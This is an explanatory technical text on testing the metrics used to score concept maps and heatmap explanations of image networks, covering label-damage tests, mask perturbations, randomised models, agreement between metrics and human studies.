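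Top-and-random sampling fails for a related reason. To save effort, some studies of language models compute the correlation on a sample, taking half from the inputs that activate the unit most and half at random. Oikarinen and colleagues used 25 of each. If the test adds false labels to one input in a thousand, the chance that any of the 25 random inputs receives one is about 2.5 per cent. Otherwise, the score almost always stays the same.

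Real labels can have the same gaps as the artificial ones. CoSy, which compares generated pictures of a concept with ordinary photographs, treats every photograph as lacking the concept, although some will contain it. Its two metrics, inverse AUC and the difference between means, suit this test because missing labels hardly affect them, but neither gives much protection against names that are too specific.

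Deleting labels at random may not closely imitate choosing the wrong word, so the researchers repeated the tests on ImageNet with real subclasses and superclasses from the dictionary WordNet. Some of the failing metrics did noticeably better on the real superclasses, with AUC rising from 17 to 52 per cent, but none reached the 90 per cent mark, and no passing metric fell below it.

The AUPRC that passes treats the label as the prediction. The version described earlier for heatmaps, which ranks pixels by activation, corresponds to what the paper calls inverse AUPRC. Inverse AUPRC passed on real units but failed in the simulation when the concept was present in about half of the inputs. Doubling such a concept makes it cover nearly all of them, so any ranking has a precision close to 1. Small parts of an image are far from this case because they cover few of its pixels.

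### Units whose meaning is known

A metric could pass tests with damaged labels and still score a wrong concept above the right one. Oikarinen and colleagues checked for this on units whose meaning they knew. Most were either output neurons, which stand for a class by design, or the concept neurons of a bottleneck model. They scored every unit against every concept in a list and measured how consistently the correct pairs scored above the incorrect ones. A perfect metric would get 1, and random guessing would get about 0.

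Averaged over ten settings, correlation ranked first, cosine similarity second and AUPRC third. IoU came fourth, narrowly ahead of precision. The researchers suggest that metrics lose useful information when they binarise activations, and that no single threshold suits all the units in a layer.

Cosine similarity is sensitive to constant shifts in activation, a defect that neither label test exposes. Its score on this test dropped from about 0.9 to below 0.05 when the researchers added 1 to every activation of a bottleneck model's concept neurons. This shift doesn't change what the network can compute, since the next layer can cancel it. Correlation is unaffected because it subtracts the mean first.

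Correlation across pixels would also be a reasonable localisation score. An unrelated map scores about 0 whatever the size of the concept, and dimming a map or adding a constant to every pixel doesn't change its score. In the ten-cell example from earlier sections, map A, which is faint but stays inside the concept, scores 0.76, and map B, which is strong but spills over, scores 0.81. Taking the square root of every activation changes these scores to 0.91 and 0.68, which reverses the order. So correlation needs no threshold, but its rankings still depend on how the activations are scaled, and activations have no natural scale.

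Oikarinen and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on this ranking because output neurons may differ systematically from units in the middle of a network.

### Why IoU passes in spite of its threshold

Both label tests change c and leave the cut on a alone. IoU can therefore pass with a badly chosen cut.

Suppose a concept covers 5 per cent of the pixels, and a strict threshold leaves a mask covering 0.5 per cent, all of it inside the concept. The IoU is 0.10. Deleting half the concept's labels at random lowers it to 0.09, and doubling them lowers it to 0.05. Both falls are far larger than 0.001, so IoU passes the tests. Yet a looser threshold on the same map might have given an IoU close to 1, and the tests would not reveal this. The researchers also tuned the threshold for each metric in most settings, so the results describe IoU with a good threshold, which an evaluator without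 labelled examples may not have.

One of the eight settings tested the output neurons of a scene-recognition network. IoU fell for only 57 per cent of these units when labels were missing, compared with an average of 93.6 per cent across all eight settings. The threshold for the mask may have been too strict. When the mask is much smaller than the concept, IoU is close to the paper's precision, which on average does not change when labels are deleted at random. Precision fell for 48 per cent of the same units, about what chance would give.

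The image experiments also used one label per image rather than one per pixel. Randomly deleting half of a wing's pixels would leave a speckled annotation that no person would draw.

### Moving the mask instead

A spatial version of the tests would grow, shrink or shift the annotation mask to mimic the errors that people and models make. No one appears to have done this systematically for concept maps, but the effect on an ideal map's score is easy to calculate. Suppose a concept covers 1 per cent of the image, and the map is 1 on the concept and 0 elsewhere. Every metric in the table gives this map a score of 1 against the correct mask, and the columns show its score after each change to the mask.

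| Metric | Mask grown to twice its area | Mask shrunk to half its area | Mask moved clear of the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| IoU | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Correlation | 0.70 | 0.71 | −0.01 |
| AUPRC (ranking pixels) | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| AUROC (ranking pixels) | 0.75 | 0.997 | 0.49 |
| Mass inside | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

Mass inside does not change when the mask is too large, and AUROC hardly changes when it is too small. A mask that is too large is like the earlier error of choosing the overly broad name "animal", and a mask that is too small is like choosing the overly narrow name "dog".

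Image segmentation researchers routinely run such tests. In *Boundary IoU*, Cheng, Girshick and colleagues (2021) grew, shrank, shifted and simplified hand-drawn object masks, jittered their outlines and punched holes in them. They found that IoU is less sensitive to boundary errors in large objects, because an object's interior grows faster with size than its outline does. The earlier example of strips shifted by 3 pixels showed the same effect.

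Their tests also exposed faults in two metrics meant to focus on boundaries. Trimap IoU is computed only within a band around the annotated outline. It fell to 0 as masks shrank but never fell below some positive value as they grew, so it favours oversized masks. A boundary F-measure did not respond to small errors, then dropped from 1 to 0 within a short range. Cheng and colleagues propose computing IoU only on the parts of each mask that lie near its own outline, within about 2 per cent of the image's diagonal. On a crop of 224 by 224 pixels that is 6 pixels, a fifth of the width of a cell in a 7 by 7 grid. For most concept maps, this score would mainly measure how the software enlarged the grid.

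Other segmentation studies use similar disturbances. *SegCol Challenge* (2024) grows, shifts and partly hides masks of tools and thin folds in colonoscopy images, in 30 steps, and *Maximum Matching Accuracy* (2026) also splits, merges and removes masks. *From Formulas to Protocols* (Pang and Zhao, 2026) divides a metric into five stages and uses synthetic predictions to test the effect of changing one stage at a time. The first stage covers whether and how to threshold the prediction. Unlike the label tests, a test built this way could vary both the mask and the threshold applied to a concept map.

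The closest existing work on graded maps concerns salient objects, the things in a photograph that draw the eye. *Structure-measure* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2017) compared metrics on 5,000 maps from five detection methods. One test also scored a blurred spot in the centre of each image, which ignores the image's content. A good metric should score the spot below the average of the five real methods. The paper's own metric scored it higher on only 11 of 1,000 images, while average precision and the area under the ROC curve did so far more often. This test would suit concept maps well, since birds also tend to be in the middle of the photograph.

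They also altered the outlines slightly and checked that the ranking of the maps stayed the same. The metric should be insensitive to these changes, unlike those in the label tests. How much imprecision is harmless depends on the part, because an error of 3 pixels is trivial on a bird's body but serious on its leg.

Another test swaps in the mask from a different image, which should lower a good map's score. This test was too easy in *Enhanced-alignment Measure for Binary Foreground Map Evaluation* (2018), where every metric gave the wrong mask the higher score less than 0.1 per cent of the time. Swapping the masks of two parts of the same bird, such as the leg and the wing, would be a harder test for concept maps.

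### Planted concepts and randomised models

All these tests assume that the mask marks the region the model uses, but in a photograph the model may use the background. Synthetic images give the researcher more control. The benchmark CLEVR-XAI, by Arras and colleagues, contains 10,000 computer-generated scenes, each with 3 to 10 simple objects on a plain grey surface. The software produces the masks automatically by rendering each scene a second time with the lights off and every object in its own flat colour.

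Each scene comes with questions, such as what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of. The question determines which object is relevant, so a map that highlights every object won't score well. There are 39,761 questions about a single object and another 100,000 that are more complicated.

Even here, the right answer is partly a matter of definition. To find the tiny cyan sphere, a network has to rule out the other objects, so a map that gives them some weight may be faithful. For the complicated questions, Arras and colleagues concede that there is no unique way to decide which objects are relevant. They made several masks for each question, ranging from the few objects the question picks out individually to everything in the scene.

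CLEVR-XAI compares explanation methods using two metrics, mass inside and size-matched overlap, but does not test the metrics themselves. Testing them would require artificial maps with known faults, such as one that covers only half of a sphere or one that also covers its shadow. Even then, tests on planted objects with crisp edges would not show how a metric handles less clear-cut cases, such as "mainly yellow" or the boundary of a neck.

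A different kind of check is to randomise the model, either by replacing its learned weights with random ones or by retraining it on shuffled labels, and see whether its heatmaps change. A heatmap that stays the same can't depend on what the network learned. Arras and colleagues consider this a useful auxiliary check, but not a direct assessment of an explanation for a real prediction.

Randomising a network's weights can also test a metric, since a localisation score should fall to chance level when the maps come from a randomised network. If it doesn't, the fault may lie with the method that produced the maps rather than with the metric. Akhtar points out that a method which pushes its heatmaps towards the foreground will score well on localisation whatever the model does. Such a method would keep its high score after randomisation, even though the metric was measuring overlap correctly.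 Passing the test is also only weak evidence that a metric is good, because random weights damage a map so badly that even a crude metric's score should drop.

### Do the metrics agree with each other?

If two metrics measure the same quality, their results on the same maps should be similar. Vandersmissen and Oramas (2024) tested this in *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations*, using class heatmaps from eight methods on ImageNet photographs. The table shows some of their results for a ResNet, including two methods whose maps they also blurred. RISE hides random parts of the image and records the effect on the class score.

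| Method | Pointing game (higher is better) | Average drop (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 91.9% | 14.0% | 0.642 | 0.134 |
| Grad-CAM | 86.3% | 15.0% | 0.616 | 0.169 |
| Integrated Gradients | 81.7% | 96.9% | 0.500 | 0.059 |
| Integrated Gradients, blurred | 82.1% | 45.0% | 0.550 | 0.134 |
| SmoothGrad | 89.5% | 97.0% | 0.387 | 0.101 |
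| SmoothGrad, blurred | 89.0% | 49.1% | 0.565 | 0.109 |

Integrated Gradients had the best deletion score of all eight methods and nearly the worst average drop. RISE had the best insertion score and the best average drop. Changing the settings within a metric, such as the filler for hidden pixels, mattered much less than changing the metric.

Blurring a map adds no information about the model, yet in the study it roughly halved the average drop of both methods and made their deletion scores worse. Maps made from pixel gradients have a few bright specks on a dark background, so multiplying an image by one darkens almost everything. Average drop therefore partly measured how grainy the maps were. Concept maps range from smooth Grad-CAM blobs to the broken-up maps of sparse autoencoders, and it would be easy to check whether a light blur reverses their ranking, which would show that the ranking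 depended on texture.

Vandersmissen and Oramas also correlated the metrics across images, separately for each explanation method. With scores aligned so that higher always meant better, insertion and deletion had correlations of −0.64 to −0.72. They infer that the two encode opposite notions of a good explanation. The cause may be simpler. When the network is very confident about an image, its class score tends to stay high along both curves, which improves the insertion score and worsens the deletion score, whatever the heatmap shows. Dividing each curve by the score for the full image would show how much of the negative correlation remains.

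The pointing game barely correlated with the other metrics, with coefficients between −0.30 and 0.09. The researchers conclude that it is a poor way to evaluate explanations and advise against using it, but their results don't quite support that. The pointing game records only a hit or a miss, and 80 to 93 per cent of the maps were hits, which leaves little variation to correlate. It also measures alignment, while the other metrics are meant to measure faithfulness. We would expect the two kinds of metric to disagree if the model uses the background. Agreement would also prove little, since two metrics can share a bias towards large or smooth maps.

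### Do they agree with people?

Counting pixels can miss differences that people see at once. Fan and colleagues describe two maps of a handwritten digit, each with a black square cut out. In one the square lies inside the digit, and in the other it touches the edge. Both maps have the same numbers of correct and incorrect pixels, and therefore the same IoU, but Fan's team considers one more seriously damaged. Their own metric compares the map with the mask block by block, and they report that it ranked some example maps in the same order as participants in a user study.

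Human studies provide weaker evidence for the names given to units than they seem to. Oikarinen and colleagues knew of no human study that had used any of the metrics that passed their tests. Most studies had measured recall or something close to it, partly because recall requires fewer ratings. It requires them only for the images that activate the unit, while IoU also requires them for all the other images, most of which don't contain the concept.

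Human agreement is a sensible target for a metric of alignment but a risky one for a metric of faithfulness. For the X-rays marked with a small cross, for example, a metric chosen to match radiologists' preferences would give a high score to the explanation method that hid the model's mistake.
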